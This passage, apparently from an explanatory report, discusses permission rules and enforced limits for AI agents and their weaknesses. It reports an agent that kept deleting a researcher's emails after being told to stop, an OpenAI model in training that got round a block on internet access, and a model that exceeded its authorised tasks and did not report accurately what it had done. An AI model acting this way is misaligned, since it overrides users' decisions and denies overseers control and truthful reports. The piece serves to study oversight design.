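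The comparison is also weaker because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group showed a statistically reliable difference from the group that approved everything, but not from the other group.

An "ask" rule leaves the user in charge, but she still has to make the decisions, and if she approves most requests without much thought, the rule protects her less than it seems to. If she already knows that she never wants an agent to delete anything permanently, she would do better to say so once. For actions whose acceptability depends on the details, such as spending, she could set a limit on the amount. The four rules in the experiment didn't include this option.

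### Limits outside the model

Telling an agent to ask doesn't ensure that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. If the email program had required her approval for every deletion, the agent's failure to follow the instruction would have mattered much less.

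Developers of coding agents already provide controls of this kind. According to Yan, Anthropic's Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, which the application enforces, for actions such as running commands, accessing files and visiting websites. It also has an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings and fixed policies with a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system keeps the agent inside. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such barriers out of their tests, so the figure may be lower than 19.2% for agents that run behind them.

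Enforced limits can also fail. The program has to identify what each tool does, and companies describe their tools in different ways. Yan built a classifier to sort tools into categories, and in a test of simulated "never" rules it let through 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. An agent may also find a way around a limit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got round a block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

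Some limits are also hard to enforce without relying on the agent's judgment. A program can block an agent from posting on a forum, but if the user sometimes wants it to post, the agent has to work out whether each request includes posting. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and gave failures of this kind as a reason. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and had not always reported accurately what it had done.
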